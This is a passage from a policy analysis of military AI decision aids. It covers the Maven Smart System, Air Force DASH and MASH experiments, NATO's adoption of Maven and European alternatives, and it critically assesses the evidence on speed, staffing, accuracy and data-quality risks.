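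The 2026 study's summary describes the Iraq cell as a team of 2,000, but a cell that benefits from 2,000 staff may have fewer members. If the Iraq figure includes everyone who supported the cell, the corps's figure of 20 should include its supporters too. Palantir's engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises and deployments. At least 21 software companies helped develop the system, and some of Probasco's interviewees put the number as high as 70. Analysts elsewhere maintain the official records that targeting depends on. It is unclear how many of these people to count, but the total would certainly be higher than 20.

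Even with matching head counts, an exercise and a war do not make a controlled comparison, in which the corps would give similar crews the same problem and change only their tools. The staff in 2003 worked around the clock for weeks against an enemy who hid and shot back, in a country full of civilians. The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon were working towards shots at practice targets. Much else changed in the two decades between, including the supply of commercial satellite pictures. Probasco notes that without MSS, the Army's fire support staffs have no easy access to satellite data, so some of the gain may come from better access to pictures rather than from machine learning. The corps was also an unusual test unit. Colleagues called O'Callaghan, its AI fires officer, one of the best artillerymen in the country.

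MSS plausibly saved a lot of work. Without it, soldiers collect the data, ask for permission and match ammunition to targets by hand. MSS highlights images for analysts to review, then sends their request to the officers who choose targets, on to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. Removing so much retyping and telephoning should reduce the staff a headquarters needs. The evidence supports a large saving in this one process, but it doesn't justify planning a headquarters on a ratio of 100 to 1.

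There is much less evidence on accuracy. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm do worse when the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. These accounts are encouraging, but they don't show how many errors went unnoticed. A contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously as it changed. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed how well the project team managed its contracts and reached a favourable verdict.

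Army leaders have since set a more ambitious goal, reported in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. They want a unit to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting both the targets it chooses and those it dismisses. If a cell of 20 people split the work evenly and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If three people had to look at every case, each would have 24 seconds. Many dismissals are presumably quick, which would leave more time for the hard cases, but the goal still leaves little time for the vetting, legal advice and collateral damage estimates that doctrine requires before a strike.

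### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has come closer to a controlled comparison. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers spend two weeks in Las Vegas with air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight. The developers watch the officers manage a simulated battle, write software to help with one narrow decision, and then compare how people perform with and without it.

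Most public information about the trials comes from official accounts. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), written for the public affairs office of the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, covers the first experiment. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) covers the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) covers the third. All three report initial results.

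| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards an object, from attack to rescue | Which available weapon system best suits a target | Which full plan to propose, with routes, timing, fuel and supporting forces |
| Software teams | Four industry, one military | Six industry, one military | Six industry, one military |
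| Speed | Average decision time of crews with software fell seven-fold | Software answered in under 10 seconds | Software answered in under a minute; people took about 19 minutes |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure |
| Quality | Software errors on par with human errors | Software accuracy on par with humans | Best software 97% viable; people 48% |

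DASH 1 has the most fully described design of the three. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. The crews therefore had more practice by the time they used the software, though practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain in speed. The published results also mix two kinds of performance, since the gain in speed is for people and software working together, while the solution counts are for the software alone.

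Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the experiment, was pleased that after a week's coding the software made errors at about the human rate. But at that rate, software that produces three times as many answers as a crew in the same time also produces three times as many wrong ones, which someone then has to find.

The same problem was larger in DASH 2, where two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading 300 options at 10 seconds each would take an officer 50 minutes. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, told The War Zone that unaided crews took about 16 minutes to do the whole task (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The software therefore has to rank the options and discard most of them, and the quality of its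 ranking matters far more than the number of options it can generate.

Claude's account is also more guarded than the official one. He said the software took eight seconds to generate 10 options, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. That is about three times as many options, far from the 30-fold increase in the Department of War's account, though the two may describe different tools or different ways of counting. He added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. He expects that a person will have to check the options for the foreseeable future, so a fair comparison would add the time for checking to the software's eight seconds.

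In one case, according to the Department of War, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Many of the errors therefore had the same cause, which helps developers because one repair can remove many errors. But shared causes also weaken the evidence from repeated tests. A tool that ignores cloud will get every cloudy target wrong in the same way, so 6,000 answers to 20 problems are much weaker evidence than answers to 6,000 separate problems.

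DASH 3 produced the strongest result on quality. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to build complete plans, such as a bomber attack with several possible routes, each with its own needs for refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and suppression of air defences. The best tools scored 97 per cent for "viability and tactical validity", compared with 48 per cent for people. If this gap held in operations, the common worry that speed reduces quality would seem misplaced for this kind of planning.

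The comparison favours the software because it sets the best tools' score of 97 per cent against a typical human score of 48 per cent. Henley does not name the people who judged the plans, or state whether they knew which plans came from software. The human score is also surprisingly low. Perhaps the judges were strict, or the time was short. The battle managers may also have been working outside their usual jobs, because in a real operations centre specialists in tankers, cyber operations and electronic warfare would contribute their own parts of such a plan. Outperforming a small crew at this work does not show that the software would outperform a full staff.

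First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so a plan can evidently count as viable and still need work. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the series, said his team saw no hallucinations. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as delays and closed airfields. This gave only a limited check on the weakness that Claude had described in DASH 2.

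### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools for all three decisions in a larger experiment called MASH, with "multi-decision" added to the name. The first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third added the supporting forces (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Different companies had built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory, called an orchestrator, passed data between them. A government-owned connection reduces the problem of proprietary interfaces because it makes it easier to drop one vendor's tool and try another's.

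Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier, but could complete five or six in that time with the software. His account covers only one crew, which had a week's practice between the two attempts. The developers sat behind the operators and changed the software as comments came in. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, saw the number and quality of plans rise markedly in the second week. That rise could reflect better software, more experienced users or both, and a new headquarters would start without the practice or the developers. When DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared in July, Ohlund's team was still analysing the data and reported only "initial trends" that resembled the earlier results.

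Connecting tools creates a risk that the single-decision experiments could not reveal. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and a mistake in any one ruins the final plan, only about 73 per cent of plans will be sound (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Having people check the work between stages can raise that figure, but each check uses up some of the time the tools save. The most informative result from MASH would therefore be the share of complete plans that were valid, compared with the share of valid outputs from each tool on its own.

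Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which a Space Force officer led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The laboratory's software recorded each crew's work with and without the vendors' tools and showed the crews the measurements immediately. This is better than asking people afterwards how much time they saved, but Henley gives no performance figures.

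All of these experiments used simulated battles, and the organisers kept them unclassified so that companies and allies could take part. Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who handles integration for the team, says a tool moves to classified networks after it has proved itself. The tools therefore did not have to handle an old entry in the live MIDB (the official database of foreign facilities) or write an order that TBMCS (the old air-planning system) would accept, both of which an overlay must do.

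The gain in speed is nevertheless probably real for the narrow decisions that the Air Force tested, because it was large and appeared on several different tasks with software from several companies. Its effect on a whole operation depends on how much of the total time those decisions take. Suppose it takes two hours to go from a first report to an approved strike, and choosing the weapon takes 16 minutes of that. Cutting the 16 minutes to eight seconds would reduce the total to about 104 minutes, a saving of 13 per cent. The rest of the time goes on steps such as measuring coordinates, vetting, legal advice and waiting for approval.

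### Experiments across the combatant commands

The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) test whether headquarters around the world can work from the same data, a broader problem than the small decisions by small crews that the Air Force tests. U.S. Northern Command started the series, and the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, took it over in 2023. Staffs at several combatant commands work through a common scenario on shared software, so the experiments can reveal missing data feeds or incompatible formats that a single-site trial would not.

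The connection made in the CDAO experiment let planners check a proposed operation against available supplies, a capability they had lacked. The experiment did not show how many hours they saved or how often the supply figures were right. To find that out, organisers would need a second group of planners working on the same problem with the old tools. GAO's complaint that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress towards joint command and control applies here too.

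Thunderforge takes AI further into planning by using language models and AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to help staff draft plans and test them in simulated wargames. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced that the company Scale AI would lead the project. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The announcement described the system's purpose but gave no trial results.

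Thunderforge will also be harder to test than a DASH tool. Judges can usually tell whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target, but a plan for a month-long campaign is harder to judge because its success depends on what an opponent does, and experienced officers will disagree about it. In one workable test, two groups of planners would prepare for the same crisis, only one with the software, and a panel would grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The organisers would also need to count factual mistakes separately, since graders can easily miss a wrong ammunition figure in a well-written plan.

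### Maven's spread and what it proves

MSS spread through the armed forces while the experiments went on. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said it had 20,000 active users by 2025. At a conference in September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that about 50,000 people were using it in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He named the war with Iran, which began between those months, as a cause of the increase.

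This is fast growth for military software, though 100,000 people are only about 3 per cent of the Pentagon's roughly three million personnel. The count includes both officers who rely on MSS all day and officers who rarely open it, and officials may not have counted users the same way each time. Wide use does show that the system can run in many headquarters, which a two-week experiment cannot show.

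In 2024, Probasco found that part of the original Project Maven had become a programme of record at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, while the corps's version of MSS had no guaranteed long-term funding. It depended largely on temporary research contracts, and some companies worked on it at a loss. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling for MSS to more than $1 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make MSS a programme of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year.

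That status would bring steadier funding, but it could also make the software harder to change. The corps improved MSS by setting loose goals, trying rival vendors on the same task and replacing companies within a 90-day cycle. If the new programme moves at the usual slow pace of a programme of record, the Scarlet Dragon results will be a poor guide to how fast the programme can correct its mistakes.

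Another measure of success is the number of systems MSS has replaced, which Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, puts at "six, eight, ten". Defense One reports that this count covers only tools for analysing data, not official databases such as MIDB. A list of the retired systems and their running costs would be better evidence of a saving than this loose range. Stanley also credits MSS with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 a tenfold increase on what was possible before. These totals also depend on how many aircraft, missiles and prepared targets a force has, so they don't show how much the software contributed.

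### Errors, failures and jamming

Most of the published results cover speed and staff numbers, which are easy to measure and explain to Congress. Errors appear mainly as a single percentage or the phrase "on par", but a commander needs to know what kind of errors they are. A plan that wastes fuel by sending a tanker to the wrong place counts as one invalid option, and so does a plan that may kill people by bombing the wrong building. The published figures also do not separate false alarms from missed targets. Operators can catch a false alarm if they check the picture, but they may never learn about a vehicle that the software failed to flag.

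The Pentagon's office for independent trials, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether systems work in realistic conditions. It produced neither the 20-for-2,000 comparison nor the DASH figures. The comparison rests largely on interviews with people who built or used MSS, and the Air Force team that published the DASH results is also responsible for developing the capability. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the Air Force did bring in specialists from its research laboratory to collect data on performance and workload, which is more than many technology demonstrations do. But it has published only selected results from that data, without the number of runs, the spread between crews or the scoring rules.

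Jamming is another gap in what the trials have measured. Ohlund and his colleagues often describe future battles in which an enemy attacks every link, and some DASH problems involve electronic warfare. But solving such a problem on a screen in Las Vegas is different from using software whose own connection keeps failing, as might happen to units in the Army's Project Convergence and NGC2 field exercises. A tool may also need more computing power than a front-line headquarters has. Mazol calls secure computing one of the department's biggest challenges and wants to provide it from containers near the troops.

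The staff savings make a software failure more serious. In 2003, a headquarters that lost one computer system still had hundreds of people who knew how to do the work by telephone and on paper. A cell of 20 does not, and after a few years its members may never have worked without the software. An exercise could measure the effect at little cost if the organisers disconnected the aid halfway through, without warning, and recorded how long the crew took to produce its next valid plan, how many targets it lost track of, and how many people it had to call in to help.

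## What NATO's adoption has shown

The American trials took place mostly within one country's armed forces, whereas NATO has 32 members, each with its own equipment, secrets and parliament. Missing data and incompatible systems are therefore harder to fix in NATO. In 2025 its military headquarters still bought a version of the Maven Smart System (NATO MSS) and began attaching it to the command systems already in use.

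### Thirty-two armed forces and one headquarters

*NATO’s digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that European countries, and often the separate services of one country, run command systems that exchange little data. A radar from one manufacturer may be unable to send its raw data to another manufacturer's command system. Such mismatches go back decades, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*, and include secure radios that cannot communicate with foreign models and fuel nozzles that don't fit foreign tanks.

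Common message standards solve part of the problem. Link 16 lets a frigate and a Patriot air-defence battery share what they have found, but only after each has processed it. A radar picks up echoes, called plots. The system's computer decides which plots are aircraft or other targets, turns those into tracks, and discards the rest as clutter. Only tracks go out over the link because, as ECFR explains, raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s. An AI decision aid that reads Link 16 traffic therefore cannot recover the discarded plots. Suppose two ships each pick up a faint echo from the same low-flying missile, and neither echo is strong enough to count as a track. Both ships discard their echoes and headquarters receives nothing, although the two echoes together might have revealed the missile.

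A country that supplies intelligence to NATO can also restrict which allies see it, so each record needs a label that software can read and enforce. Two officers at neighbouring desks may therefore see different maps. Summaries are harder to label than single records. If a language model summarises 12 reports, and one of them can be shared with only five allies, giving the summary the strictest label would hide it from most of the headquarters, but a looser label could reveal the restricted report's contents. This problem will come up often on a platform designed to combine data.

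Most of the sensors and forces belong to the members, so a blank area on NATO's map could mean that nothing is there, that the country covering it has withheld its data, or that its system cannot connect. Hegseth could give every US military department 30 days to catalogue its data, but no NATO official can give France or Turkey such an order. The alliance relies on persuasion and common rules instead. Its Data Strategy of May 2025 promotes a coordinated approach to handling data, according to Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025). The paper urges members to build data sharing into new systems from the time of purchase.

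### The Air Command and Control System

NATO had earlier tried to solve the problem for air operations by replacing everyone's equipment. In July 1999 its management agency signed the first contract with industry to implement the Air Command and Control System (ACCS), a single system meant to manage all of the alliance's air operations (NATO, 1999). The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs the alliance's information systems. Sixteen years after the first contract, NCIA's *NATO signs initial contract for ACCS In-Service Support (ISS)* (2015) still said that ACCS would, "when rolled out", replace NATO and national systems from northern Norway to eastern Turkey.

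Parts of ACCS were delivered. Defense Daily reported the handover of the first element, a deployable package based at Poggio Renatico in Italy, when the contract was worth about $2.8 billion. A $105 million contract also expanded the project to include missile defence, according to Shephard Media's *ThalesRaytheonSystems to upgrade NATO ACCS*. That work involved 15 industrial partners in eight countries and was due to be completed by 2018.

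A later version, Addendum 3, passed final acceptance in March 2024, nearly 25 years after the first contract. In *ACCS Addendum 3 Achieves Final System Acceptance (FSA)*, the contractor, Thales Raytheon Systems, still expected an operational evaluation for NATO. France was preparing to use this version as its national air command system at Lyon.

NATO has since begun another programme, Enhanced Air Command and Control (eAirC2). In July 2026 it gave contracts to two American companies, Anduril and Palantir, and the French company Athea, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026). Each company will install its product in NATO environments for evaluation in realistic scenarios. NATO will then choose one. The winner will supply a common data platform, and NATO plans to add capabilities to it in phases.

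The official announcements do not explain why ACCS took so long. A likely reason is that when a system is meant to replace equipment in so many countries, they must agree on what it should do, and their needs change during the years it takes to build. An overlay avoids much of that negotiation because each member can keep its own system.

### Buying Maven in six months

NCIA and Palantir completed the purchase of NATO MSS on 25 March 2025, for use by Allied Command Operations, the half of NATO's command structure that plans and runs operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that the purchase took six months from the statement of the requirement. The agency said the system was for intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions. In *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (RUSI, 2025), an analyst at the London defence institute called the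 pace "insane by defence standards" and said that military software is typically out of date by the time it has been bought, certified and deployed.

Some of the time saved probably came from having no competition. The allies agreed to buy from Palantir without inviting rival bids, a method called sole-source procurement. A representative of SHAPE, the headquarters of Allied Command Operations, defended the choice by saying that Maven was already "active and proven" across nine NATO nations (Rozouvan, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, Janes). NATO did not disclose the contract's value, so outsiders cannot compare the price with that of an alternative.

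NATO members use the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise to check whether their systems work together, so it was an obvious place to test Maven, which is meant to connect them. A NATO official told Rozouvan in April 2025 that staff would demonstrate Maven there that year but, for unspecified "technical reasons," would not formally test it alongside other systems. Timing may explain this, since NATO had owned the software for only a few weeks. Maven went into use that spring without a formal test at the exercise. The official hoped for deeper involvement in the 2026 exercises.

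SHAPE first used NATO MSS in an exercise in May, during STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2025. In August, more than 100 people trained on it at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which directs NATO's largest exercises. They were preparing for STEADFAST DUEL 2025, the first NATO exercise to train all three joint force commands at once: Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in the United States. In the Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, calls the exercise the operational command's first real test of the software.

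By March 2026 SHAPE and Brunssum had the Maven Smart System, and Norfolk expected it in April or May. Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, was more cautious than most officials who have discussed it publicly. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he said (Rozouvan, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). He wanted clear constraints on using AI in decisions and care over how data enters and leaves the system.

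### What NATO certified in June 2026

On 22 June 2026 NATO MSS reached what SHAPE called "full technical operational capability". Four days later, NCIA's acting chief operating officer confirmed in a letter that the system had met that standard and all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). The NATO Security Accreditation Board separately approved it to run on NATO's classified network. David said this allowed NATO to use the system "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

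Some reports, including Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, omitted the word "technical". The omission matters because armed forces normally declare full operational capability when units have the equipment and are trained and supported to use it. The June milestone means that the agency responsible for the software considered it to have met everything on the customer's list. SHAPE did not publish that list. Its announcement says the milestone "paves the way" for installing the system across the subordinate headquarters, so the rollout was not yet complete.

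Security accreditors examine who can enter a system, how it protects classified data, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A platform can therefore pass even if one of its models regularly mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher. Neither accreditation nor the approval described above provides an error rate, a comparison of decisions made with and without the software, or evidence that members' own national systems are connected to it.

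By July, NATO staff were using the system to follow Russian troop movements, according to *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian report by 24 Канал that cites The Times.

### How the platform joins old systems and new models

Like the US version, NATO MSS is an overlay that translates data from existing systems into a shared model. In an alliance, a battalion listed under different codes in two national databases can therefore appear on the map as the same kind of object, with the same fields for location, strength and supplies. The platform applies permissions according to the user's identity and need to know.

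Data from one ally can reach another's officers only if its restrictions stay attached to it. NATO has two standards for this, one for the format of a confidentiality label (STANAG 4774) and one for binding the label to the data (STANAG 4778). According to Rozouvan, David has stated that NATO MSS complies with both. Compliance means the platform can transmit restrictions correctly with the data, but governments still decide how restrictive their labels are.

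David told a Brussels conference that his team of eight had integrated 15 systems in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. That is fast compared with the history of ACCS, but the count does not distinguish read-only connections from those that can also write data back.

David also counts applications that NATO staff have built themselves. In the speech, shortly before the June accreditation, he said there were fewer than 50. On 30 June he said there were more than 50, though he dated those to 2025. He expects hundreds of people to be building software on the platform by the end of 2026. That could recreate the spreadsheet problem, with several home-made tools for the same job and nobody to maintain a tool after the officer who wrote it moves to another post.

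The platform accepts AI models from different suppliers, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. David said that companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain had connected their products to it, and that NATO's innovation programme, DIANA, had picked 10 more prototypes from 425 applications. This variety gives NATO other options if a model supplier suddenly withdraws. However, staff would have to test the new model in every application that used the old one, and it would still run on Palantir's platform.

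### Exercises and their missing results

STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 ended on 13 May, about six weeks before the technical milestone. Officials have cited it as evidence of extensive testing. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, said his staff had tested the system's ability to automate "scripting and opposition forces responses". The system was thus used, in his description, to help run the exercise by writing its storyline and producing the enemy's moves. This is useful, but different from helping a commander direct forces.

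*AI in Audacious Training* (2026), from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, explains how this works. A large exercise depends on a long list of scripted events, such as a cyberattack on a port or a reported convoy, which organisers feed to participants to force decisions. Experienced planners used to write most of these events by hand. NATO MSS can now draft a storyline and a set of events for planners to edit. During the exercise, another application proposes how the enemy might react to the allied side's actions, so the officers playing the enemy can keep up.

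In LOYAL LEDA 2026, an exercise for lower-level headquarters, a small team from the Joint Force Training Centre gave an AI agent the exercise's reference documents and used it to help generate events during the unscripted phase. The trial helped the team identify constraints, but the published account does not describe them.

As of May, the two training centres were still setting up a plan to measure the benefits and had published no results. They may compare old and new methods on the time needed to write the event list, the number of versions planners produce, the speed of responses, staff workload and how much material they can reuse. Experts will also judge whether the generated events are relevant and the enemy's actions credible. The plan is sensible, and more than many military AI projects have published, but it leaves out a risk specific to this use. If the models that generate the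 enemy's moves also help the headquarters predict them, staff may get used to an enemy who behaves as the software predicts.

The closest thing to a measured gain comes from DINO SAAR, a separate NATO tool that plans air-to-air refuelling. *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, reports that staff used it in two 2025 exercises, RAMSTEIN AMBITION and STEADFAST DUEL, where it worked with NATO's existing air command systems. It found plans that needed fewer tankers for the same missions. This suggests that a tool for a single task can bring savings without replacing the older systems, but the command has not said how many tankers it saved or what planning method it compared the tool with.

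The same command is developing MEDUSA, which combines data from drones, radars and other sensors. Its designers want it to flag degraded or faked inputs and to show users the data quality and confidence levels that older message formats often omit. NATO expected a first validation by the summer of 2026.

Few NATO staff have criticised the system publicly. Morley expressed caution, but most of the officers quoted are responsible for introducing the system or preparing exercises with it. David told the Brussels audience that there was a misinformation campaign about Palantir and "nothing negative" about the programme. Every large software project has faults, so a published list of this system's faults, with the dates when engineers fixed them, would support NATO's case better than David's assurance.

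### National alternatives

Several members have chosen not to adopt the system used by NATO's headquarters. France tested its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise shortly before NATO MSS was accredited. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, presented Arcadia as a response to Maven and questioned whether France should adopt the American product "blindly". There are no public figures for Arcadia's speed or accuracy to compare with NATO's. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters story of November 2026, quotes Alexandre Lahousse of the French procurement agency as saying that Arcadia will use several suppliers and be ready for the field by mid-2027.

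Germany also wants a platform in service from 2027. An anonymous source told Reuters that Germany's shortlist does not include Palantir, and that the candidates could not match Palantir's software but should meet about 80 per cent of Germany's needs within a year. That figure is only one person's forecast, and the missing 20 per cent could be minor, such as a few convenient displays, or essential, such as the connection to the artillery.

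*NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (Kort.news, 2026) reports that the Netherlands has used some Palantir software on a small scale since 2010 and now wants a European alternative within two years. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister for arms procurement, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge of AI and decision-making, but that this knowledge is "very fragmented". He expects to need a combination of Dutch and other European suppliers.

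European companies have noticed the demand. In November 2026 the German firm Helsing launched Clarity, which runs hundreds of military AI agents on the customer's own servers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*). Clarity does not yet have a record of use comparable to Maven's in US commands.

### The dispute over one American supplier

Supporters of Maven argue mainly from need and experience. General Alexus Grynkewich, the American officer who is NATO's top commander, told Reuters he had not yet found another system that could combine such varied data as flexibly. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads Allied Command Transformation, argues in Defense One's *NATO innovation chief* (2026) that deterring Russia depends partly on showing that the allies can adopt new technology as quickly as Moscow, though he has not argued for Palantir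 specifically. By that reasoning, waiting two years for a European product is itself a military risk. Chatham House thinks that a fully European infrastructure would take years, perhaps decades, and that separate national strategies could fragment the alliance's shared systems.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who has an obvious commercial interest in the outcome, put it more harshly. On 27 November 2026 he told European journalists that the people in charge of innovation policy either lacked competence or were unwilling to make hard decisions, according to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026).

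Opponents fear that Washington could use the dependence as leverage. In October 2026, Ukraine reported that restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, had stopped terminals from working on fast-moving platforms and hampered its interceptor drones. American and Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, Reuters). Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

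Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told Gray that "there are no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch off NATO's system. David says NATO's data is stored on NATO servers in NATO data centres. If both are right, the comparison with Starshield is weaker than it looks, because a satellite terminal constantly needs its supplier's network, whereas installed software can keep running after its supplier stops cooperating.

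But the software would age, and NATO would still need security patches, new connectors whenever a member changed its system, and engineers who understand how the platform works internally. Mosley said customers can operate it independently of Palantir, and that many do. However, operating a system is easier than repairing or extending it, and his assurance covered a shutdown but not how long NATO could manage without updates. An exercise in which NATO's own engineers fixed a fault and added a new national data feed without Palantir's help would give members better evidence than the company can.

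Export law gives Washington another form of control. According to ECFR, Ukraine at first could not fire British and French Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles at targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data needed US approval under American arms-export rules. The case shows how a US licence can limit an operation that two European governments support, even without a kill switch. It concerns missiles, however, so it does not prove that the same rules would stop a NATO headquarters from using Maven.

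In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven, calling it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether Palantir's staff take part, and that any who did would be citizens of the country concerned and hold the required security clearance. His reply addresses the worry about foreign staff, but not the German officer's objection to giving a private company's employees access.

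Some critics object to Palantir itself. Kort.news mentions the company's work for Israel during the war in Gaza and for the US immigration agency ICE, where Amnesty International has reported human rights violations. These objections would remain even if NATO owned the servers and could repair the code itself.

Replacing Palantir would leave much of Europe's wider dependence on the United States in place. *A European Way of War Without the United States* (Stewart, 2026) points out that European defence planning has assumed American support for command, integration and operational reach. A German or French platform would still have less to display if the United States stopped supplying satellite data and intelligence. Yet software can also create a new dependence, because whoever controls the interfaces influences which other products can connect. The French institute Ifri (2026) writes that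 sovereignty is now expressed "less in laws than in lines of code". If Palantir also wins the eAirC2 contract, it would supply both the general data platform at NATO's headquarters and the one supporting its air operations.

ECFR proposes open standards so that members could buy from Palantir, Helsing or anyone else and still exchange data. All participating governments could read the source code, and an independent multinational body would certify and distribute it, much as the Linux Foundation looks after the core of Linux while many companies adapt it. If the United States refused, the EU and its closest allies would have to build their own architecture, which ECFR admits would be expensive. Many governments would also have to agree on a design and keep to it. ACCS was developed that way, and it took a quarter of a century to reach a version that NATO had still not evaluated in operation.

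## Where the connection between old and new systems fails

An overlay avoids the long negotiations that slowed ACCS, but the new software has to work with the old databases, message formats and clocks. Most of the resulting failures arise where one system passes data to another or where nobody recorded the data, and they can happen without enemy action or a bad model.

### Hidden technical debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared a shortcut in code to a loan, because it saves time now but creates extra work later. Engineers call this technical debt. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015), a paper by a team at Google, applied the idea to AI. It suggested that machine learning may account for as little as 5 per cent of the code in a mature system. The rest is mostly "glue code", which moves data in and out of the model.

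Sculley and colleagues describe several kinds of technical debt that command systems also carry. Some programs use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge, so the maintainers can't warn those programs' users before changing the model. Models also adapt to faulty inputs. If a sensor has always placed objects 20 metres too far east, a model trained on its reports learns to allow for the error, and repairing the sensor then makes the model's output wrong. Sculley and colleagues summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". They drew on experience at Google and did not measure how often such failures happen.

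For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and parts of Africa, in fields such as health care and conservation. They found that 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early fault in the data causes damage much later. Armed forces have published no comparable survey, but their databases are older than most, and fewer outsiders can inspect them.

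### Stale records

A record that was accurate when an analyst wrote it can be wrong by the time a planner reads it. Suppose 1 per cent of the sites in a database change their use each year. The chance that a site still has its original use after *t* years is e^(−0.01*t*). If the records are seven years old, 1 − e^(−0.07), or about 6.8 per cent, of them are wrong.

Staff who work through 50 such records a day will use three or four wrong ones. If an AI decision aid lets the same staff work through 1,000 a day, they will use about 68 wrong ones. The number of wrong records used rises twentyfold even though the error rate stays the same.

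The 1 per cent is an illustration, since the US military has not published a real figure for MIDB. In wartime the true rate could be much higher, because forces move into schools, warehouses and factories to avoid attack. Vetting can stop a wrong record from leading to a wrong strike. If it catches nine out of ten, about seven of the 68 get through, but vetters may not catch as large a share when they have 20 times as many to check.

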